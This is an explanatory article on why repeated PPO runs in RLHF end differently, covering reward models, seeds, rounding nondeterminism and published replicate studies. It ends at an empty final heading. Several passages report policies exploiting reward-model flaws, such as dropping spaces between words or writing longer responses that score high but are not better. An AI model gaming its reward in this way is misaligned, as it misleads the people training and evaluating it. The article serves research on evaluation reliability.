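# Repeated PPO runs in reinforcement learning from human feedback: what averaging shows and what a single run can hide

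## How reward models are compared through PPO training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good summary. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, treats it as one part of post-training, which is the further training after a language model has learned to predict text.

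Reward models differ in size, training data and design, so developers need a way to compare them. A quick test is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the people (or the stronger model) who labelled them. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make the later training arbitrarily slow. Researchers therefore often run a slower test as well, in which they train a language model against each candidate, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimization), and evaluate the resulting model.

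### The pipeline

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so developers first train it on example answers until it responds in the right form. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI pipeline for summarising Reddit posts, using a fine-tuning set of 116,722 posts with human-written summaries.

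Next comes the reward model. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model and add a small output layer that produces one number, the score $r_\phi(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The training data are preference pairs: a prompt, the response $y_c$ that a labeller chose, and the response $y_r$ that the labeller rejected. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training minimises

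$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and in practice it varies between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained reward models at three sizes, with four seeds each. At the middle size, 2.8 billion parameters, validation accuracy barely varied between seeds (0.669, with a standard deviation of 0.003), but the models' average score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

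In the last stage the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the model that trains against the reward model. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Huang and colleagues used 0.05. Because $\beta$ trades distance against points of reward, a reward model with widely spread scores in effect faces a weaker penalty at the same $\beta$, and for a fair comparison Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on one scale before training.

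### Four models and one update

PPO uses at least four models, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists with their starting points. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and changes during training. The reference model is another copy that stays frozen. The reward model is also frozen. The value model, or critic, usually starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alongside the policy.

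In each PPO update, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. This prediction serves as a baseline. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that without a baseline there is no way to tell whether a reward of 10 is good or bad. The advantage is the reward received minus the reward predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and it clips the update to limit how far each step moves the policy. The value model then adjusts its predictions towards the observed returns, and the loop repeats with new responses from the updated policy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) writes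 out this loop as an algorithm.

Huang and colleagues processed a million responses in batches of 512, or about 2,000 iterations of this loop. Newer algorithms such as GRPO drop the value model and compare each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. The rest of the procedure is largely the same.

### Measuring the result

The most readily available measure is the proxy reward, the score that a trained policy receives from the reward model it was trained on. It shows whether the optimisation worked, but it cannot rank two reward models, because each policy is scored by a different model with a different zero point. The proxy reward can also rise while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. This happens because a reward model only approximates what people want, and enough optimisation pressure leads the policy to outputs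 where the two differ.

Asking people about true quality costs a great deal, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a machine in their place. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, declared its scores to be the truth, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. On those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then ran PPO against the proxies. The score from the large model is the gold reward. In their experiments it first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its start, following

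$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Past that distance more training makes the policy worse, which means that the gap between two reward models depends partly on when the experimenter stops.

Later studies adopted the same set-up. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model but optimised with methods other than PPO. A gold model scores every policy by the same standard at almost no cost per answer. Its weakness is that it is itself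 a reward model, and Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment does not cover labelling errors, where a labeller's choice fails to match what people really want.

The third common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or a strong language model, prefers the policy's response to a fixed alternative. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare their policies' summaries with human-written ones, in random order, and their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of the time. Win rates can also be biased. In this case, the judge may have favored longer summaries, which the trained policies tended to write.

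A policy can earn a high proxy reward and still have a low win rate. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs reached a higher training reward than the others, even with the KL penalty included, but each won less than 20% of its comparisons. Their policies had started writing words without spaces between them.

Some comparisons use ordinary benchmarks instead. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, researchers ran PPO against a range of reward models and averaged each resulting policy's score over nine tasks. The policies trained with decent or better reward models all reached similar scores. When scores are this close, it is important to know how much of a small gap is due to chance.

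### Runs, seeds and what the average covers

A run is one execution of policy training, from the starting checkpoint to the final policy. A seed is the number that initialises the random choices made during the run. Two runs can have the same reward model, prompts, $\beta$ and other settings, and differ only in the seed. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) compares reward models for mathematics through four PPO runs each. The seed in those runs influenced the initial state of the value model and the order of the training data, which together are enough to change the course of training.

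"Averaged over three PPO runs" then has an exact meaning. The experimenter takes reward model A and trains three times from the same checkpoint, with three seeds. This yields three final policies. Each one goes through the same evaluation and gets a score, and the reported figure is

$$\bar{s}_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(s_{A,1}+s_{A,2}+s_{A,3}\right).$$

The mean score $\bar{s}_A$ describes the recipe "PPO against reward model A" and may not equal the score of any of the three policies. Anyone who wants to use the result has to pick one of those policies, which has its own score.

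Sampling three responses per prompt from one trained policy gives a steadier estimate of how that policy behaves, but it doesn't show what a second training run would have produced. Repeatedly scoring the same policy, with new prompts or another pass by the judge, has the same limit. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt to score each policy, and separately reported the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

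Averaging model weights is different from averaging scores. Developers sometimes merge several trained models parameter by parameter, and the RLHF Book mentions this as a way to combine specialised models. The result is a new model, whose score may be above or below the mean of the original models' scores.

Coste and colleagues' study of ensembles, which are groups of five reward models that differ only in seed, uses averages in several ways. One of their methods trains the policy on the mean of the five scores. Their main PPO plot shows results "averaged over three PPO seeds", with standard deviations. The other PPO plots use one seed, but their curve for a single reward model averages the results of five policies, each trained on a different member of the ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which also addresses overoptimisation, averages over three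 seeds for each method.

### Three quantities with the name variance

RLHF papers use the word "variance" for several things, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about reliability.

Run-to-run variance is the variance of the final measurement $s$ across runs that share every setting except the seed. It is the variance that matters for comparing reward models, and estimating it requires more than one training run.

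Reward variance belongs to a single policy at a single moment. Razin and colleagues define it, for a prompt $x$, as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right],$$

the spread of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's various responses. It equals half the expected squared gap between two independently drawn responses, so it measures how clearly the reward model tells likely answers apart. A high value here is mostly welcome. If all likely answers score about the same, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, and Razin and colleagues proved that the time to a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. In their experiments a reward model with perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.111 improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own answer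 pairs correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. (They trained with RLOO, a cheaper relative of PPO.) None of these figures says how far apart repeated runs would land.

In the third sense, variance is the spread of the gradient estimates used for individual updates. PPO estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of responses, because computing it exactly would require every possible response, and another batch would give a somewhat different estimate. Larger batches and a good baseline both reduce this variance, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of the RLHF Book, accordingly describes PPO's usual way of computing advantages as a way to reduce variance. Noisy updates may well make repeated runs diverge, but showing that a method "reduces variance" in this sense does not show how closely its final policies agree.

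### The inference at issue

PPO comparisons are expensive, which limits the number of training runs. *Efficient RLHF* left out PPO on all of a model's parameters because of its "extreme cost". *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) took reward models through a full pipeline and had people judge the results, but cost limited it to nine reward models. The expense gives researchers a reason to train only once per reward model and pick the winner from those runs.

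Suppose the policy trained on reward model A ends with a gold reward of 1.2 and the policy trained on B with 1.0. This shows that one policy trained on A scored higher than one policy trained on B. To conclude that A is the better reward model, we also have to assume that repeating both runs with new seeds would give similar scores, or at least keep them in the same order. Coste and colleagues rely on this assumption openly when they give "the low variance observed" as their reason for using one seed in most PPO plots, and they could check it against the three-seed runs in their main plot. A study with only one run per reward model cannot test the assumption with its own data.

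## Why runs with the same settings end differently

How close a repeated run ends to the original depends on how much chance enters the run and how training affects the resulting differences. A lot of chance enters, since Huang and colleagues had each policy write a million responses of 53 tokens, and the training code drew all 53 million tokens at random. The seed controls draws like these but not the small rounding differences in GPU arithmetic, which also vary from run to run.

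### Random choices in one run

The training code first shuffles the prompts. Each of Huang and colleagues' runs went through the prompts about 8.6 times, with a new shuffle each time. The order determines which prompts share a batch and which ones the policy trains on early, while it is still close to its starting point. In some recipes the seed also picks the prompts. *WinDOM* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a small model to find items on a computer screen, where the seed selected 8,000 training prompts and then set their order and the random draws for the responses.

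PPO also makes several passes over each batch of responses and can randomly reshuffle the batch into new minibatches on every pass. OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, which Huang and colleagues rebuilt in an earlier project, did this.

Sampling responses is the largest source of random draws. A policy gives a probability for every possible next token. The code draws one token, appends it and repeats. A different draw leads to a different response with a different reward, and the policy learns only from the responses it happened to produce. When training runs on several GPUs, each process needs its own stream of random numbers. OpenAI's 2019 code added 100,003 to the seed for each additional process. As a result, the same seed gives different responses on four GPUs than on eight.

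In some recipes, the value model's initial weights add randomness. The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so the seed doesn't affect its initial weights. OpenAI's 2019 code started the output layer at zero, so the seed didn't affect that layer either. If the output layer starts with random weights, two runs have different baselines for their first batches, and the same response can get a positive advantage in one run and a negative advantage in the other.

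Adapters can also start with random weights. Adapters are small matrices that developers add to a model and train while the original parameters stay frozen, which saves memory. In LoRA, the most common version, each adapter is the product of two matrices, one that starts with random numbers and one that starts at zero. Their product is zero at first, so every run begins with the same policy, but the random matrix limits the directions the first updates can take.

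Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass, would add another source of variation, but Huang and colleagues turned it off because it interferes with PPO. PPO's update uses the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when it was sampled. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update. With dropout on, two passes through an unchanged policy give different probabilities, so the ratio already differs from 1 and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

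### Rounding and batch size

Even if the seed fixes every random draw, two runs can compute slightly different numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which Huang and colleagues used for part of their training arithmetic, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If we add 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. If we add the two 1s first and then 256, we get 258. Formats with more digits reduce the error but don't remove it, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

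Varying batch size is a more important cause of differences between runs than the timing of GPU threads. The software may add numbers in a different order when it processes 30 texts together than when it processes 31, so the result for one text can depend on how many others the GPU is handling. The batch can change constantly while a policy generates responses, because new responses enter and finished ones leave. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism. A common explanation was that a GPU divides a long sum among many parallel threads, which finish in an unpredictable order. But in a test reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thousand repeats of one matrix multiplication on a GPU gave results that were identical down to the last bit.

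Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs also changes the order in which numbers are added, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to the few highest-scoring of many subnetworks, so a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks handle the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how this turns a small numerical error into a large change in the output.

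The reward model's scores shift for similar reasons. To score texts of different lengths together, the code pads the short ones with blank tokens. Huang and colleagues padded on the right when they trained their reward models, but generation in PPO required padding the prompts on the left. For the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, this difference changed the average score by 0.0005 points, while the standard deviation of its scores on validation data was about 1.9. Huang and colleagues considered the change generally negligible.

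Much larger shifts can come from faulty code. A user of the first version of RewardBench scored one dataset with the same reward model at batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3 and got accuracies of 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the maintainers looked for the cause and found several faults in commonly used software. With one type of model, five copies of the same text in a single batch received scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. With another, the software cut off the last token of some texts, which the reward model uses to compute its score.

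After the maintainers changed the padding and truncation and used the correct prompt format, the original model's accuracy stayed between 0.452 and 0.461 at batch sizes from 1 to 20. A stronger reward model's accuracy still moved from 0.764 to 0.776, a difference of 11 prompts out of 985, and the maintainers concluded that an error of 1 to 3% was unavoidable for most accuracy results. Accuracy makes the problem look somewhat larger than it is, because a tiny change in score can reverse the order of two nearly tied responses. PPO trains on the score, and the stronger model's average score for the preferred responses moved by only about 0.01 points. Rounding in the reward model is therefore unlikely to change a run's outcome by biasing the rewards, but it does make two runs slightly different, and PPO can enlarge the difference.

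### How PPO enlarges a small difference

Suppose two runs share a seed and differ only in rounding. One standard way to draw a token is to give each token a slice of the interval from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability, and pick the token whose slice contains a random number. Rounding moves the edges of the slices very slightly. If this changes one draw in 100,000, then about one in four batches of 512 responses with 53 tokens each (27,136 draws) will contain a changed token, and Huang and colleagues' runs had about 2,000 batches.

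After one changed token, the rest of the response can be completely different. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the same effect in a model that always picks the most likely token, where rounding can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. The changed response gets a different reward. PPO code usually rescales the advantages in a batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so one changed reward slightly alters the weight of every other response. After the update, the runs have different policy parameters, which affect responses to all prompts. In the next batch, more of the sampled tokens differ between runs. The value model also trains on different returns, so its baselines differ too.

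To compare this with supervised training, let $\theta_k$ and $\theta'_k$ be the parameters of the two runs before update $k$, $B_k$ and $B'_k$ their batches, $g$ the direction of the update and $\alpha$ the step size. The gap after the update is

$$\theta_{k+1}-\theta'_{k+1} = (\theta_k-\theta'_k) + \alpha\big[g(\theta_k,B_k)-g(\theta'_k,B_k)\big] + \alpha\big[g(\theta'_k,B_k)-g(\theta'_k,B'_k)\big].$$

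The middle term exists in any kind of training, because models with different parameters respond differently to the same data. The last term comes from differences in the data. In supervised fine-tuning with the same shuffle, it is zero because both runs use the same human-written summaries in the same order, however far the models have drifted apart. With different shuffles, the batches differ, but both models have seen the same examples after a full pass. In PPO, each policy generates its own training data, so once the policies differ, their data differ for the rest of training.

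Supervised training can also magnify tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing a single bit in a network's initial parameters led to a vastly different final model. But with a fixed dataset, two runs still train toward the same answers, even if their parameters diverge.

Huang and colleagues measured how quickly a small numerical detail affects PPO by comparing two versions of Adam, the optimiser that sets the size of each parameter's step. The versions differ only in where a constant of 0.00001 enters the formula. After two passes over the same recorded prompts, responses and rewards, one version had moved the policy about six times as far as the other, measured by approximate KL divergence. The most affected token had become 1.8 times as likely, against 1.2 times with the other version. Huang and colleagues pointed out that this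 would raise the KL penalty in the next reward calculation and "could get compounded". In the larger of their two models the KL divergence spiked, and in one seed it reached 17.5. The experiment shows an early difference passing into later updates, but it doesn't measure differences between seeds, because the optimiser is a setting.

Many systems also generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same parameters. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used generation program, reports that reinforcement learning amplifies these differences and can become unstable as a result.

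Parts of PPO work against the drift. Clipping limits each update, and the KL penalty pulls every run towards the same starting model. OpenAI's 2019 code also raised the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ when the KL divergence went above a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below. These mechanisms limit how far a policy moves from the starting model, but they don't keep two policies close to each other, since both can be equally far from it in different directions.

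### When runs fork

Small differences may leave the final scores scattered around a typical value. But if the reward model has a flaw that a policy can exploit, the runs can separate into two groups.

An exploit is a type of response that the reward model badly overrates. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy has produced. Suppose the starting policy writes the exploit once in a million responses and this rate doesn't change. The chance that a run of a million responses never contains it is

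$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.37.$$

PPO directly reinforces the exploit only in runs that sample it, where the response gets a large advantage and becomes more likely. One sample may not be enough for the exploit to spread, because it is a single response among hundreds and the next may not come for a long time. Once the exploit appears in every batch, it can spread quickly. Suppose it depends on one token and occurs in one response out of 500. If its probability rises by 20% per batch, the point at which PPO's usual clip removes the incentive to go further, it will appear in half of all responses after about 30 batches.

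*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that, at the end of this process, its policies fell into fixed patterns with uniformly longer responses. These responses earned unusually high rewards, but people and GPT-4 did not find them better. The training loss converged smoothly throughout, so the collapse could not be detected from it. Two of Huang and colleagues' four 1-billion-parameter seeds were over-optimised, which is also consistent with a fork, but four runs are too few to tell two clusters from a wide bell curve. The clusters may also be temporary. In the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments, some settings that looked stable for a while showed the same upward trends in their training measures, which suggests that longer training would have led to the same collapse. Two runs on different sides of a fork may then differ mainly in when the exploit emerges.

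### A repeat with the same seed

Researchers have to repeat a run without changing anything to see how much variation remains when the seed stays the same. Hsu, Ko and colleagues did this once in *LODESTAR* (August 2026), but they trained with GRPO, so their result is only indirect evidence about PPO.

Hsu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write a short piece of text for a second, frozen model's prompt. The text was meant to make the frozen model less confident when it read a misleading passage. They scored each run by the frozen model's mean F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, on 5,008 questions from five datasets. The training-data seed determined how a run grouped and ordered its 1,939 training questions. The trainer's own seed was the same in every run.

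| Run | Training-data seed | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 0.5343 |
| Same-seed repeat | 42 | 0.5333 |
| New seed | 43 | 0.5283 |
| New seed | 44 | 0.5390 |

Repeating a run with the same seed moved the score by 0.0010, while the standard deviation across the three different seeds was 0.0054. The repeat was not an exact copy of the original run. Hsu and colleagues report that the order of floating-point sums, the sampling of responses and the placement of the reward-scoring processes still differed. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the order of the training questions mattered more than these other differences combined.

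One repeat is weak evidence for that, however. If same-seed runs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0054, two runs would land within 0.0010 of each other about one time in ten. The set-up may also hide differences between policies that could show up in a PPO-trained assistant, which has to answer every prompt itself. Here, each run ends in a single short text, and two policies with quite different parameters can produce texts that work equally well.

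The method's average gain of 0.0191 is about 3.5 times the standard deviation across seeds, which is the relevant comparison for judging whether the gain would hold with a new seed. The paper describes the gain as more than ten times the noisiest level of variation, which is true relative to the 0.0010 change in the same-seed repeat but not relative to the variation across seeds.

### What a fixed seed provides

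Setting a seed doesn't guarantee that a run can be repeated exactly. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports results from single training runs with seed 42. It warns that a new run on another system may not produce identical weights, because the GPU operations were not deterministic.

Repeating a run exactly also requires controlling the arithmetic. The *Reproducibility* instructions for slime, an open-source reinforcement learning framework, specify deterministic modes in both the generation and the training software and a fixed method for combining results across GPUs. With deterministic generation, LMSYS got identical training curves from two reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. vLLM's *IsoExec* (August 2026) presents a way to remove the mismatch between generation and training when a model is spread over many GPUs.

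This control helps developers find bugs. They can reproduce a failure, or change one line of code and know that any difference comes from that change. It also lets researchers vary one source of randomness, such as the prompt order, while holding the others fixed.

Reproducing a run exactly doesn't show that its result holds for other seeds. In a fully deterministic system, the final score is a function $s(A, z)$ of the reward model $A$ and the seed $z$, so running seed 42 a thousand times gives $s(A, 42)$ a thousand times. Comparing reward models requires knowing how $s(A, z)$ changes with $z$, and these repeats contain no information about that.

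Using the same seed for two reward models doesn't solve the problem either. In a deterministic system, both runs start with the same policy, prompts and random draws, so their first batches of responses are identical. The reward models score those responses differently, so the first updates differ. From the second batch on, the policies write increasingly different responses, and the shared seed no longer ensures that chance affects both runs equally.

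*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives in reinforcement learning, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds for each. It measures how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. For seeds 1, 2 and 3, the accuracy objective gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness objective gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness objective scored higher with seeds 1 and 2, but someone who ran only seed 3 would see the accuracy objective score higher, and rerunning that seed exactly would only reproduce the same ranking.

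## How far apart repeated runs have landed

In some published measurements, repeated runs ended within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. The widest gap is in Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, which used PPO against a learned reward model. Their runs produced both a useful summariser and a policy that had stopped putting spaces between words. Most of the narrow gaps come from GRPO and similar algorithms, with a reward based on something a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem.

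### Four seeds at three model sizes

Huang and colleagues repeated their whole pipeline with four seeds at each of three model sizes: 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each seed at each size, they trained a separate fine-tuned model, reward model and PPO policy, which gave twelve policies. They used the same learning rate for every stage and size, with no tuning between them, and kept the failed runs in the results.

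The failures were the two over-optimised runs at 1 billion parameters, whose KL divergence from the starting model reached about 50 and 85. Responses had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 50 is almost 1 per token. At that divergence, the policy typically gave the tokens it wrote about 2.6 times the probability that the starting model gave them, and at 85 it gave them about 5 times the probability.

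The KL penalty should have discouraged this. With $\beta = 0.05$, the two runs paid

$$0.05 \times 50 = 2.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 \times 85 = 4.25$$

points of reward for moving so far. For comparison, the 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores on validation summaries had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The exploit more than covered the cost, because both runs still finished with a higher total reward than the other two. (Each seed had a separate reward model, so the totals are not on exactly the same scale, although Huang and colleagues shifted every reward model to give human-written summaries an average score of zero.) Yet these are the two policies that won less than 20% of their comparisons with human-written summaries.

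Validation accuracy gave no hint of trouble. The four reward models at each size were almost interchangeable by this measure:

| Reward model size | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.628 | 0.002 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.669 | 0.003 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.689 | 0.004 |

Huang and colleagues also tested the reward models on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from their training data. The standard deviation across seeds at 1 billion parameters was 0.013, about six times as large as on Reddit posts. PPO also exposes a reward model to text unlike its training data, so reward models trained with different seeds can agree on the validation set and still disagree about the text that a policy eventually writes. The study also compared the reward models' preferences with GPT-3.5's. The two larger sizes agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77% of pairs,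 but the 1-billion-parameter models agreed on only about 40%, which is below chance. Hard optimisation against such a reward model could easily produce summaries that GPT-3.5 would rank poorly.

This helps explain why the smallest models were vulnerable, but not why two seeds failed and two did not. The seed changed both the reward model and the PPO run, so either could have caused the failures.

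### What one of those runs would have suggested

Suppose Huang and colleagues had trained only one 1-billion-parameter policy, and it was one of the two over-optimised ones. Readers who saw only the training reward would have called the run a success. If they had also seen the win rate, they would have concluded that PPO ruins models of this size, that the KL penalty was too weak, or that a small reward model is too inaccurate to train against. Researchers would naturally change a setting and try again. If the new run went well, they would credit the change, even though two of the four original seeds went well without it.

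A reader who saw only a run with one of the other two seeds would have concluded that the recipe works at 1 billion parameters without tuning. Someone who then used the recipe untuned with a new seed might have ended up with a policy that writes "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". The seed also affects the apparent benefit of model size, because the improvement from 1 billion to 2.8 billion parameters looks much larger if the smaller policy is broken.

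The same problem affects a comparison of reward models. Of the six possible pairs among the four runs, four contain one over-optimised policy and one that isn't. If someone labelled such a pair "reward model A" and "reward model B", the gap in win rate would look decisive, although both policies came from the same recipe.

Huang and colleagues describe over-optimisation only at the smallest model size. This is encouraging for the larger models, but an occasional failure can easily go unseen with only four runs per size. If 30% of runs failed, a set of four would still have no failures about a quarter of the time.

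Other findings in the study did not depend on the seed. Huang and colleagues also trained models with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used them to rank the validation pairs. DPO was less accurate than the ordinary reward models at all three sizes and with all four seeds. PPO does not always produce a wide spread, either. Coste and colleagues, who also used learned reward models, described the variance between their PPO seeds as low.

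### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning had run into this problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot called HalfCheetah to run, using TRPO, the algorithm that PPO was designed to simplify. They ran the training ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted the average of each. The two learning curves were so far apart that they looked like they came from different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over the course of training, gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$.

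That p-value deserves some caution, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues don't explain how they chose theirs. Sorting ten results from the same bell curve and putting the best five in one group will typically give a p-value of about 0.005. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading split can happen, but not how often. The spread of the individual runs is more useful for estimating that.

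They also ran PPO with five seeds per task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average final return was 2,790 with a standard error of 62. On HalfCheetah it was 2,201 with a standard error of 323. Multiplying the standard errors by $\sqrt{5}$ gives standard deviations between runs of about 139 and 722, or 5% and 33% of the average. Even with the same algorithm, the spread on one task can be a poor guide to the spread on another.

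*GzDRL* (2026) presents a training system for simulated robots that reproduces runs exactly. On a hovering task, five runs with the same seed ended with identical parameters. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the average. Rounding cannot have contributed to this variation, because the system reproduces runs exactly when the seed is fixed.

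### Near-copies of an 8-billion-parameter agent

Language models are far more expensive to train than simulated robots, and even well-funded projects repeat few runs. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used RLOO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve programming tasks in a computer terminal. The reward depended on whether the model's solution passed a set of tests. To see how much the result varied between repeats, they compared three runs from the same checkpoint.

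The runs differed in the training step at which the researchers saved the policy, and one also had a different learning rate. On the core benchmarks, the three policies' average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On a second set of benchmarks, held back during development, the averages ranged from 26.5% to 28.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Raoof and colleagues call these standard deviations conservative estimates because the changed settings could add to the spread.

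Averaging over benchmarks hides larger differences on individual ones. The three policies scored 8.6%, 12.4% and 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, but the policy that scored 8.6% did best of the three on another terminal benchmark. Much of this variation is evaluation noise. When Raoof and colleagues evaluated one of the policies twice, most of its benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and its score on a set of 50 finance tasks changed by about 11 points.

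The same paper compares eight sources of training tasks with one run each, and the replicates help in interpreting the results. Average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. The best source beat the runner-up by 4.3 points, about twice the largest gap between the near-replicates, so it would probably still lead if the runs were repeated. The other six sources are within 2.1 points of each other, and their order could easily change in a second run.

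However, the small spread is among policies saved while they were performing well. Late in the main run, the average reward fell from a peak of about 0.51 to about 0.13. The policy had begun to reason at great length instead of using its tools, and about 80% of its attempts ran out of time. Raoof and colleagues released a checkpoint from before the collapse. If each run had continued for a fixed number of steps, the final scores would also have depended on whether and when each one collapsed, and the spread could have been much wider.

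### An error margin for the ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured variation in a different quantity. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and fitted a curve to its pass rate $R_C$ as the amount of computing $C$ grew:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The model has made half its total gain at $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Two recipes can approach the same ceiling at different speeds, so comparing them at a single point in training can be misleading.

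Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times and found that the estimated performance ceiling, $A$, varied by about ±0.02. They used this as the error margin for other comparisons. For example, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early experiment, more than four times the margin. When they removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, most ceilings were similar, so they compared how fast each version learned instead.

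The three runs behind the 0.02 margin took 16,000 GPU-hours each, or about 48,000 of the project's roughly 400,000. They used a recipe that had been chosen through a long selection process. Some of the alternatives became unstable when training went beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and repeated runs of an unstable recipe may well vary by more than 0.02. The margin also applies to a fitted ceiling, which is smoother than a final score because it uses measurements from every 100 training steps, each based on 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. A lucky or unlucky last checkpoint therefore has little effect on it.

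### Three seeds at a time with GRPO

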